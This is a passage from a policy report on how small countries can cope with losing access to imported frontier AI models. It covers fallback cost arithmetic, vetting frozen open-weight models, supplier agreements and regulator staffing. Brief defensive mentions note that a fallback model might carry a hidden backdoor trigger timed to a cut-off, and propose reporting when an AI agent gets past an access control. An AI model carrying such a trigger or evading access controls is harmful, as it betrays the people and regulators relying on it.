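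These claims of heavy losses are hard to believe, because nobody can have rebuilt much around a model in three days. Most customers lost only their plans for it and could go back to the model they had used the week before. A similar order against a model that hospitals had relied on for a year would do far more damage.

New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre may have had more to lose. It had just gained access to Mythos, B2B News reports, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems. If the centre was using Mythos 5, the 26 June exemption for American organisations did not help it. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for its international partners.

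Sam Higgins, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had expected the American rules to exempt Australia and New Zealand, as such rules often do, but they did not. In Wright (2026), *A/NZ’s Anthropic sovereignty wake-up call*, Higgins says neither government seemed to have any plan in case access was withdrawn again.

Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament on 7 July that frontier models help with specific work such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that such work makes up a small part of the country's demand for AI. It said capable models were already available for most other uses. The ministry expects export controls and geopolitics to keep shaping access, and plans to work with several providers.

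### Contracts, second suppliers and people

Contracts are the cheapest protection against losing access, but also the weakest. HGM Legal advises customers to check whether the supplier must give notice, whether it owes credits for lost service, and who bears the loss when a government order stops the supplier from providing the service. A notice clause could not have helped in June, because Anthropic had no notice to pass on. Credits usually refund only fees, so the customer still has to pay for the lost work. A more useful clause would require the vendor to keep its product working with a named second model and to demonstrate the switch once a year.

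Some suppliers promise to resist orders to cut off customers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions Microsoft's commitment to go to court if a government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe. This could help a bank in Iceland if the commitment extends there, but it would not help one in the Cayman Islands.

A second supplier gives better protection, but two American suppliers are subject to the same government. Buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic protects a hospital if one company fails, raises its prices or loses a dispute with the US government, but not if that government restricts every frontier model at once. An older model from the same developer can also serve as a backup, which in June would have been enough for nearly everyone.

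In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee (2026) recommends building important services so that the AI model can be replaced. He imagines a public helpline that uses a small local model for routine questions, a frontier model for hard ones and human officers for sensitive ones. If the frontier model became unavailable, the helpline would be slower but stay open.

Staff are often the best fallback, as the nurses were when the health ministry withdrew its triage assistant. But they can fill in only if the employer keeps enough of them and they still practise the work. A government that cuts posts because AI has taken over the routine tasks, as New Zealand's planned to do in May, should take the loss of this fallback into account.

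### The arithmetic of a fallback

In *AI and sovereignty*, Allas (2026) treats independence from foreign suppliers as a kind of insurance. The buyer weighs the likelihood of a bad event and the damage it would do against the price of protection. Allas also points out that people nearly always have some substitute, even if it is an older technology or a worse product.

The expected yearly saving from a fallback is

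S = p × d × v × f

where p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, d is its length in days, v is the value of the work that would stop each day, and f is the share of that work that the fallback preserves. Suppose that in the clinic's country of one million people, public services have $1 million of work a day that depends on one American model. This counts only work that would really stop, so it leaves out whatever staff could do by hand. If there is a 10% chance each year of losing the model for 18 days, and a fallback preserves 70% of the work, then

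S = 0.10 × 18 × $1 million × 0.70 = $1.26 million a year

A government should therefore pay no more than $1.26 million a year for the fallback, unless the fallback has other uses. The 10% rate is a guess, because one suspension is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

The table compares five responses under further invented assumptions. The services pay $5 million a year in fees, which the contract would refund during a cut-off. Half of all cut-offs affect every American supplier, and the second supplier preserves 90% of the work when it is available. The open-weight fallback needs three servers that cost $400,000 each and last four years, plus $300,000 a year for electricity, staff and testing. A national model costs $20 million a year and preserves as much work as the open-weight one.

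| Response | Yearly cost | Expected yearly saving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund clause | $20,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Second American supplier | $200,000 | $810,000 | $610,000 |
| Open-weight model on local servers | $600,000 | $1,260,000 | $660,000 |
| Second supplier and open-weight model | $800,000 | $1,440,000 | $640,000 |
| National model | $20 million | $1,260,000 | –$18.7 million |

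The second, third and fourth responses have such similar net benefits that small changes in the assumptions would reorder them. If p is 5%, the second supplier is clearly better, with a net benefit of $205,000 against $30,000 for the open-weight model. If three-quarters of cut-offs affect every American supplier, the second supplier's net benefit falls to $205,000 even at p = 10%, while the open-weight model's does not change. A minister should choose the second supplier if the main worry is that a company will fail, and buy servers for the open-weight model if it is that the US government will cut off access.

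If nobody has tried the open-weight model beforehand and engineers need six days to get it working, it preserves work on only 12 of the 18 days. By the same formula, the expected saving then falls to $840,000 a year, so having the model ready on the first day is worth another $420,000 a year.

The figures are much smaller for a single clinic. If the note-writing program saves five doctors an hour a day each, at $80 an hour, it is worth $400 a day. A fallback would then save the clinic an expected $500 or so a year, which would not pay for a server but might cover a second subscription. Without a fallback, the doctors can write their own notes for the 18 days the program is unavailable. Local computing capacity makes sense only if many services share it.

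#### What a local data centre does and doesn't protect

New Zealand has approved a $3.4 billion data centre in Southland, and Amazon is investing in Auckland. B2B News points out that local data centres keep data in the country but do not change who controls the models. If a local data centre runs Claude for Anthropic, a US government order to withdraw access stops it there too. Local servers protect a service only when someone in the country holds the model's weights and may lawfully run them.

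Between emergencies, a health ministry could also use the same three servers for its own tests, or for records that must not leave the country, as long as it could clear the servers within hours.

### Leicht's case for diverse import deals

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues for buying access to frontier models instead of trying to build them, and distinguishes three risks that need different remedies.

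The mildest risk is that a supplier raises its prices or keeps its best version for other customers. A country can deal with this by keeping the ability to switch suppliers. A more serious risk is reduced supply. Running models takes a lot of computing power, which an exporter might divert to its own training runs or to customers at home. Leicht compares this to an oil cartel and recommends buying from data centres in several regions, such as Norway and the Gulf. The worst risk is a complete cut-off. Leicht thinks full insurance against it would bankrupt a country, and suggests using secure local servers for national security work and having allies keep a developer slightly behind the frontier, such as Mistral, in business as a shared fallback.

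Leicht argues that ordinary subscriptions cannot provide this security because young companies keep changing their products and terms. Governments should sign framework agreements with developers that secure government supply and set conditions for private buyers.

All this assumes that a country needs the best models. Leicht argues that firms with weaker AI will lose customers to rivals, that officials will be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges, and that attackers will have strong models whatever happens. Singapore's ministry thinks most users can manage with less. Both can be right, because the need for a frontier model depends largely on whether someone is competing against its user. Last year's model may be good enough to write a clinic's notes, but a bank's security team has to defend against attackers.

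Writing before the suspension, Leicht described a cut-off as a "nuclear option" that would wreck the exporter's credibility. The June order was less dramatic but more worrying, because the United States cut off all its allies over a disputed security flaw, without trying to extract anything from them. A government that considers only whether the United States would want to coerce it will therefore underestimate the risk of losing access.

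The plan is also hard for a small country to carry out. Leicht expects importers to negotiate jointly and to bargain with whatever the AI industry needs from them. Iceland can offer electricity for data centres, but the Maldives has much less to trade. A country that signs deals with several American developers also still depends on the US government, which has authority over all of them. Leicht prefers the United States to China as a supplier, and has co-written a proposal for promoting American AI exports to allies, but accepts that some countries will benefit from dealing with both.

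### What AI companies have promised small states

Several governments have signed agreements with AI companies, and none of the published terms guarantees continued access to a model.

Australia signed an agreement with Anthropic on 1 April 2026, ten weeks before the suspension. The text published by the Australian Government (2026) covers safety research, energy, start-ups and training, but not continued supply, and is "not intended to have legal effect". Australians lost access to Fable 5 at the same time as everyone else.

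Malta made a deal with OpenAI that covers its whole population of about 540,000. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that anyone who completed a course on AI would get ChatGPT Plus free for a year. At the list price of $20 a month, this would be worth about $130 million if every resident took it up, but the financial terms were not disclosed (The Next Web, 2026). The announcement does not cover what happens if the service becomes unavailable, and after the free year each person has to pay to keep it.

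Singapore's agreement involves the most money. MDDI's *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore* describes a commitment of more than S$300 million by OpenAI and a laboratory that is planned to grow to over 200 jobs. If access is withdrawn, local engineers who can build AI services can help by moving a service to another model. But the ministry did not announce any guarantee of continued access.

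Rwanda's three-year agreement with Anthropic includes training, credits for government developers and 2,000 Claude licences for teachers. Chile's agreement with OpenAI is non-binding and specifies no investment, according to *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026). These deals mostly help people start using a product, which increases the damage if they lose access to it.

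OpenAI offers American public bodies firmer terms, with an agreement that runs from October 2026 to December 2028 and a 50% discount on one of its security products. These bodies are also much less likely to lose access because of an American export order.

A small state could ask a developer for promises it can keep without disobeying its own government. Lutnick's letter required a licence, so the developer could promise to apply for one immediately on behalf of named hospitals and agencies. The state could keep a verified list of their users ready, which would avoid the nationality problem that made Anthropic cut off everyone. The developer could also agree to keep each older model running for at least a year after replacing it. Anthropic's older models stayed available after the June order, so this promise would have protected most services.

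Diplomats would have to negotiate the exemptions. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that leaders at the June summit discussed access for "trusted partners". No small importer is in the G7, so each would have to ask for access itself or find a larger country to ask on its behalf.

### National and regional models

Some governments would rather own a model than negotiate for access to one. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) find four main motives: keeping critical systems secure and running, earning some of the profits, making models fit local languages and law, and influencing international rules. They think these aims are often legitimate, but that almost no country can be independent in everything AI requires, from minerals and chips to data and skilled people. They recommend that governments list their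 dependencies, reduce the ones they can, and use standards that make suppliers easier to replace. The two think tanks behind the report, Brookings and CEPS, receive money from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell foreign alternatives to the models these governments want to own.

The best case for a local model is that it serves local languages. Lee argues that SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for South-east Asian languages, has to serve languages and customs that global developers neglect, but does not have to beat frontier models on every test. It can also keep routine services going during a cut-off. Latin American countries have a similar project called Latam-GPT. A country that wants a model for everyday use in its own language also gets a fallback for emergencies at little extra cost.

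ICTworks, a site about technology in development work, argues that the push for sovereign AI mostly benefits the companies that sell chips. Its main example is Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the American company that sells the chips such projects need. Huang told a summit in Dubai in 2024 that "every country needs sovereign AI" and has repeated the message in at least seven other countries. ICTworks compares India's $1.25 billion programme and Canada's $2 billion strategy with the $690 billion that four American companies were expected to spend on equipment and buildings in 2026. A government that trains its own model would still depend on foreign chips and often on a foreign cloud.

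Huang's interest is a good reason to distrust the claim that *every* country needs this, but it does not show that none does. The spending comparison is a decisive argument against a small country trying to match frontier developers, but a weak one against adapting an existing open-weight model, which can cost thousands of times less. Losing access to new chips would also disrupt services more slowly than losing access to a hosted model, because servers already in the country would keep working if the United States cut off chip sales.

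National models adapted from foreign ones are less sovereign than their names suggest. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore can still fall back on its own copy if access is withdrawn, but that copy may have inherited faults or biases from Qwen.

### Testing and freezing an open-weight fallback

An open-weight model already on a local server is the surest fallback if a foreign order cuts off access, because nobody abroad can withdraw it. It may also be the least vetted model a hospital uses, especially if an engineer hurriedly downloads an altered copy when the cut-off begins. A health ministry can remove much of this risk by vetting and installing a model beforehand.

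1. *Choose.* Take the developer's own release of a model that outside evaluators have tested. If the government objects to Chinese models, OpenAI and Mistral have published weights too.
2. *Freeze.* Save the exact file, the software that runs it, and the instructions and settings for each service. Keep a second copy offline.
3. *Test.* Run the frozen version on recorded consultations in each language. At the prices used earlier for testing at home, 300 notes in each of two languages take $8,000 of doctors' time.
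4. *Restrict.* Keep the server off the internet and let only approved programs reach it.
5. *Practise.* Switch the services over for one day every three months and measure how much work gets done.

Freezing the model keeps the test results valid, because the model will behave in December as it did in June if the programs around it stay the same. The practice days replace the guess of 70% with a measurement. If staff manage only half of their usual work, the expected saving is $900,000 a year, and the ministry can see which services need a better plan.

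The fallback model can have a lower pass mark than the main model, because the alternative during a cut-off is staff working without AI. The ministry should check whether staff do better with the fallback than without it. For some tasks they will not, such as setting drug doses, where a weak model is worse than a doctor with a reference book.

The model would also run for only about six days in an average year, assuming four practice days and a 10% chance of an 18-day cut-off. A hospital that used the same model every day would have about sixty times as many chances to encounter a fault that testing had missed. This comparison is less reassuring if the fault is a hidden trigger and an attacker can choose when to activate it, since a national cut-off would be an obvious time.

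A frozen model goes out of date. It will have no information about a medicine approved last month, so the program around it should look up current guidance instead of relying on the model's training data. The surrounding software needs security fixes, and the saved tests should be rerun after each one. Once a year the ministry should check whether a newer open-weight model does better.

The ministry should download the model weights before it needs them, because the US or Chinese government could stop the next release from reaching the Maldives. HGM Legal notes that the Biden administration tried to put the weights of advanced models under export control in January 2025, before the Trump administration dropped the rule. It also mentions reports that China is considering limits on the distribution of its own models.

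## What small countries have enacted and what each can sustain

Freezing and testing a fallback model takes a few weeks of an official's time, as do many other measures open to a small importer. A law can require this work, but the government still has to employ someone to do it. The most detailed comparison of importing countries' AI rules covers their laws but not the staff needed to carry them out.

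### The mapping of twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues compared the rules on general-purpose AI in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. They chose AI middle powers from different regions, taking into account which languages their researchers could read. To check that the sample covered a wide range, they scored each jurisdiction except the EU on factors such as economy, military strength and diplomatic reach. France scored highest and Kenya lowest.

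Five researchers split the jurisdictions among themselves and searched each one's statute books, official gazettes and regulators' websites. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it contained rules aimed at the particular risks of such models. They divided the 101 qualifying documents into provisions and recorded whom each provision addresses, what it requires or recommends, and how much legal force it has. Claude Opus suggested many of the entries, and a researcher checked every one against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

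The provisions fall into four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society
- testing models, or checking claims about them
- banning particular uses or abilities, and watching for breaches
- reporting serious incidents

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions cover at least three areas, but that count includes Chile, whose only entry is a bill that its congress has not passed. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) are binding, and the EU and Brazil have more than half of those. Half of the jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own.

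South Korea is at most a weak exception to the finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The paper's detailed results list Article 30 of the country's AI Basic Act as a binding duty that reaches the company that built the model, but that article mostly supports testing and certification, and it asks companies to make an effort to get certified.

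Nearly four in five of the 144 public bodies in the mapping existed before they began working on AI. Only four of the 31 bodies created for AI have enforcement powers, and one of those has only been proposed, in a Kenyan bill. An AI institute that finds a dangerous fault in a model can therefore seldom order anyone to fix it.

#### What the sample leaves out

Singapore is the smallest country in the mapping, which includes no Caribbean or Pacific island states. Schwab and colleagues warn against generalising from their sample, and the figures could be too high or too low for very small states. Many of those states have probably written nothing about general-purpose AI, while the whole EU AI Act applies in Malta and Estonia because they are EU members.

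The mapping also excludes general laws that do not mention this kind of AI. It would not count New Zealand's Fair Trading Act or Privacy Act, although both bind a clinic that uses an imported model. A low count is therefore weak evidence that a country's patients are unprotected.

#### The smaller jurisdictions

The number of provisions in the smaller places sampled is a poor guide to what would happen after a serious fault. Israel has only eight, in three documents, but its anti-money-laundering authority tells the businesses it covers to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion. The businesses already know how to file these reports, and the authority already reads them.

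Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents. Its framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a severity threshold, but it has not set the threshold. The United Arab Emirates has 32 provisions, none of which covers reporting serious incidents. Switzerland has only one document in the mapping, which an expert reviewer attributed to the country's reliance on the EU AI Act's reach beyond the EU's borders.

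### Four countries compared

Schwab and colleagues did not record how many staff a regulator has, what it spends or whether it has ever enforced anything. The table compares four countries on some of these points. Chile and Rwanda have more people than the typical small importer, but neither can set a foreign supplier's terms on its own.

| Country | Main law affecting imported AI | Responsible body | Staff | Enforcement record |
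|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore (6 million people) | Privacy law; a ban on deepfakes of election candidates; guidance on most other AI matters | IMDA and the privacy regulator; MAS for finance | Large agencies, with no published total for AI | Privacy fines, including S$1 million over stolen patient data |
| Iceland (390,000) | EU privacy law, through the European Economic Area | Data protection authority | Roughly 20 (estimated) | Fined Reykjavik over an American classroom app |
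| Rwanda (14 million) | Privacy law of 2021; a national AI policy | Office within the National Cyber Security Authority | No published total for AI | No widely reported fine over AI |
| Chile (20 million) | Privacy law of 2024, now postponed; an AI bill | Data protection agency | No board appointed by late November 2026 | None under the new law |

In 2019, Singapore's privacy regulator issued two fines totalling S$1 million after intruders stole the personal data of 1.5 million patients. It fined the hospital group S$250,000 and the company that ran the group's computer systems S$750,000. The theft did not involve AI, but the regulator could use the same powers if an AI vendor lost a hospital's records.

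Iceland has the most encouraging record for a very small state. In 2022 its data protection authority fined the city of Reykjavik 5 million krónur, about $38,000 at the time, for how its schools used Seesaw, an American app that handles pupils' work. The city had chosen the app and was responsible for the children's data, so the authority did not need to pursue the American company.

Rwanda's law requires organisations to keep personal data in the country unless the regulator authorises storage abroad. A clinic that wanted to use a hosted foreign model might therefore need permission first. A small regulator can attach conditions to that permission without negotiating with the model's developer. But if a backlog delays permission for a year, some clinics will go ahead without it.

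### Chile's privacy law

Chile passed a privacy law that nobody was yet able to enforce. The law, published in December 2024, closely follows the EU's GDPR, and La Tercera's *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) describes it as an alignment with international standards. It would govern what a Chilean clinic may do with patients' words, including sending them to a foreign model, though it is not an AI law. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, and the new agency that would enforce it was supposed to be running by 1 June.

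The June deadline passed without the government naming any members of the agency's board, according to El Mostrador's *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026). The appointments were hard to make because the president had to propose three recognised experts, two-thirds of the Senate had to approve them, and they had to give up other work. Jessica Matus, a privacy lawyer, pointed out in March that Chile's community of specialists was fairly small. In *La Agencia de Datos que Chile espera hace dos décadas* (2026), she also notes that Chile's AI bill would give the same agency power to supervise the use of AI and punish misuse. If Congress had passed that bill promptly, an agency with no board members would have been responsible for AI as well.

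By August, associations of large companies wanted the law delayed. Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) reports that they argued the law was too uncertain while the agency did not exist. The government sent Congress a bill in September. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reports that Congress approved postponing the law to 15 October 2027 and appointing the board earlier.

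Congress also enlarged the board from three members to five, so the government now has to find five experts after failing to appoint three. Mondaq's *Government Submits Bill Postponing By One Year The Entry Into Force* (2026) explains that the government's original bill addressed one possible cause of delay by letting nominees take office if the Senate missed its deadline for voting on them.

#### Whether Chile had to postpone everything

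Felipe Harboe, a former senator, proposed delaying only the agency's powers to inspect and punish, for a year, while people's rights and organisations' duties would start on time. Legal 500's *Comisión de Constitución aprueba en general la postergación* (2026) reports his warning that a full postponement would leave gaps, such as in the protection of biological and genetic data. The government answered that organisations, especially small businesses, needed time and guidance from the agency before the duties applied.

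Harboe's plan seems better for a country that depends on imported software. A hospital can list its systems and rewrite its contracts without a regulator, and a legal duty gives it a reason to start. But small firms would have had to guess what some of the rules meant, and a wrong guess can be expensive to undo.

Even a working agency would not have solved the funding problem. El Mostrador's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), an opinion column written from public universities' point of view, criticizes the law for funding the agency but providing no general funding for the public bodies that must comply. The universities have hundreds of separate systems, and they have found it easier to write policies than to find out what data they hold, where it is and who looks after it.

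#### What went wrong with the copying

The consultancy Technopolis Group sees a similar pattern across Latin America, where governments adopt international guidelines faster than they adapt them, and many countries have no data protection authority. It calls this "copy-and-paste governance". Chile set a date for its copied duties before it had the staff to enforce them, which was probably a bigger problem than the copying itself. Iceland enforces nearly the same rules with a tiny staff, but it had a data protection authority for years before the GDPR.

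Chile's national consumer agency, an older institution, did better with only a recommendation. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that the agency had advised openness about the use of AI and that industry had resisted at first. Chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI. This is one person's account, and the change may have had other causes, but the agency already had staff and dealt with those companies regularly.

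A small country that borrows a foreign law can avoid Chile's problem by appointing the regulator first and starting penalties six months after the regulator publishes guidance. The law should also set a final date for the duties to begin, or a government could postpone them indefinitely by not appointing a regulator.

### A programme at three levels

What a country can sustain depends mostly on how many people it can keep employed on AI. The table gives yearly costs in US dollars for the clinic's country of one million people. "Measured" means the figure comes from a published price or budget. Salaries are set at $120,000 a person, the figure used earlier for a testing team, but would be much lower in some countries.

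| Yearly cost | Two officials | Team of ten | Institute of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $240,000, already on the payroll (estimated) | $1.2 million (estimated) | $4.2 million (estimated) |
| Writing and marking local tests | None | $150,000 (estimated) | $600,000 (estimated) |
| Testing software | None needed | Free (measured) | Free (measured) |
| Computing, travel and legal advice | None | $150,000 (estimated) | $1.2 million (estimated) |
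| Total | $240,000, with no new money | $1.5 million | $6 million |

The institute's total falls between the published budgets of Australia's and Singapore's institutes, very roughly $5 million and $8 million a year. Those budgets are the only measured check on any of the totals.

#### Two officials with no budget line

A government can begin by assigning two existing officials to AI full time. They would take these steps in order:

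1. *Get written authority.* The head of the prime minister's office signs a one-page letter that names the two officials and tells other public bodies to answer their questions.
2. *Open a contact point.* The desk that handles cyber incidents answers the telephone, and the officials write to the main developers to propose an agreement on reporting.
3. *List the AI in use.* Each public body names its products, the vendors, the underlying models if it knows them, and the work that would stop if a product failed.
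4. *Change the contracts.* Every new purchase includes the standard clauses on versions, notice, logs and exit.
5. *Plan for a cut-off.* Each important service writes down how its staff would work without AI and practises it once a year.

The officials have about 3,200 working hours a year between them. Listing 150 products might take 600 hours, handling 20 contracts 400, and handling 40 incident reports another 400. Reading foreign evaluations might take 300 hours, regional meetings 200, and ministers' questions 500. That would leave 800 hours for an emergency such as the June 2026 suspension. These are all estimates.

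The list also takes staff time that appears in no AI budget. If 50 public bodies each spend 40 hours on it, the total is 2,000 hours. This is a smaller version of the burden the Chilean universities complained about, and it is a good reason to keep the questionnaire to one page.

Nearly all technical help at this level comes from abroad. Officials rely on foreign evaluators to test the models and on a larger neighbour for help after an intrusion. They can also ask for training material from other small states. IMDA's playbook, for example, describes courses that Estonia's economics ministry wrote for public-sector managers and developers.

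The two officials should not draft an AI statute, license products or write a long national strategy. A bill alone could easily take up their year. They should not run their own tests either, although they can ask a hospital to check a product before buying it. Their greatest weakness is that the country loses half its knowledge when one of them resigns, so they should keep their records where a third official can use them.

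#### A team of about ten

A team of ten keeps doing all of this and also tests products. Five people might do the testing, two might handle contracts and the list of systems, and one each might cover law, incidents and management.

The team's first new job is to test the products whose mistakes would do the most harm. Based on the earlier figures, five testers can cover about nine products a year. The team then records which version of each product it has approved and for which setting. After that, it prepares a frozen open-weight model as a fallback, which needs a separate budget for servers.

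The team should ask parliament for new law only after that, and two short amendments would be enough to start with. One would require companies to report when an AI agent gets past an access control, and the other large foreign suppliers to name a local representative. Both should go into statutes that a regulator already enforces.

The team would still borrow testing software, evidence on hacking and biological risks, and most of its methods. In return, it could supply translators and graders for the next international joint test. It should not build simulated company networks for AI agents to attack, train a model from scratch, or copy the EU AI Act.

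Purchasing gains alone probably don't justify ten staff in a country of one million people. In the earlier procurement example, better purchasing gained the country 4% of its spending before staff costs. At that rate, a team of ten costing $1.5 million a year pays for itself only if public bodies buy at least $37.5 million of AI products a year. The country in the example spent $20 million, so it should hire fewer people or share the team with a neighbour. A country the size of New Zealand would probably spend well over the threshold. This calculation leaves out harm prevented in private clinics and schools, which could justify a few more posts, but nobody has measured that benefit.

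#### A funded institute

A 35-person institute would cost about $6 per resident in a country of one million, a little over $1 in New Zealand, and about $67 in the Cayman Islands.

Parliament should decide which regulator must respond to the institute's findings, and how quickly, before the institute tests anything. Most of the institutes in the mapping have no such link to a regulator. The institute would then publish results in local languages and offer its tests to neighbouring countries, which could pay part of the cost. Once developers have seen some of its work, it can ask them for access to models before release. Until then, it has little to offer them.

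An institute could also combine incident reports across models and sectors. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in any jurisdiction they mapped. If a clinic, a bank and a school report the same fault to three regulators, each regulator sees an isolated mistake. An institute that received all three reports could trace them to one model.

Even a funded institute should leave most tests of whether models can help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks to the British and American evaluators. It should not train a frontier model or take over the regulators' enforcement. Its funding should run for at least five years, because specialists will not leave secure jobs for a one-year grant, and results from a single year soon go out of date.

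### Whether a very small state needs an AI body

Even a small public body needs a chief executive, accounts, a payroll and an annual audit. In a body of ten, this work might take up three posts. The other seven people would probably come from the health ministry, the central bank and the privacy regulator, which would then have fewer people who understand AI. The staff who moved would also lose the powers that made them useful, since a health regulator can suspend a clinic's program and a new AI office often cannot. The Cayman Islands plans to train its existing regulators instead, which would keep both the expertise and the powers where they are.

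When responsibility is split among regulators, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. For example, the health regulator may treat an AI note-writing program as a privacy matter, while the privacy regulator treats errors in the notes as a medical matter. Technopolis Group describes Latin American ministries, legislatures and agencies working without coordination and sometimes toward conflicting goals.

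Existing rules also leave gaps. Schwab and colleagues point out that an AI failure may trigger no reporting duty if it leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment. A program that gives wrong drug doses could meet all three conditions.

Another argument for independence is that a separate body would have less reason to hold back bad news about a popular product. In New Zealand, the ministry that wrote the AI strategy wants businesses to adopt AI faster, and officials with that goal may be slow to publish such news.

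These are good reasons to put someone in charge, but they do not require a new organisation. A very small state can assign each sector to a named regulator and send a copy of every AI incident report to its two officials. If no regulator accepts a case within five working days, the officials keep it until the prime minister's office assigns it. The officials should also have the right to publish their findings without a minister's approval, which would give them some of the independence of a separate body.

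A separate regulator makes more sense where a country wants to impose duties on developers, as Australia hopes to do, and its market is large enough that it can enforce them. A country of one million people will mostly deal with its own clinics, banks and schools. If a private school buys an AI tutor that gives pupils dangerous advice, the parents need to know whom to call, and that person needs the authority to get the education regulator to act.
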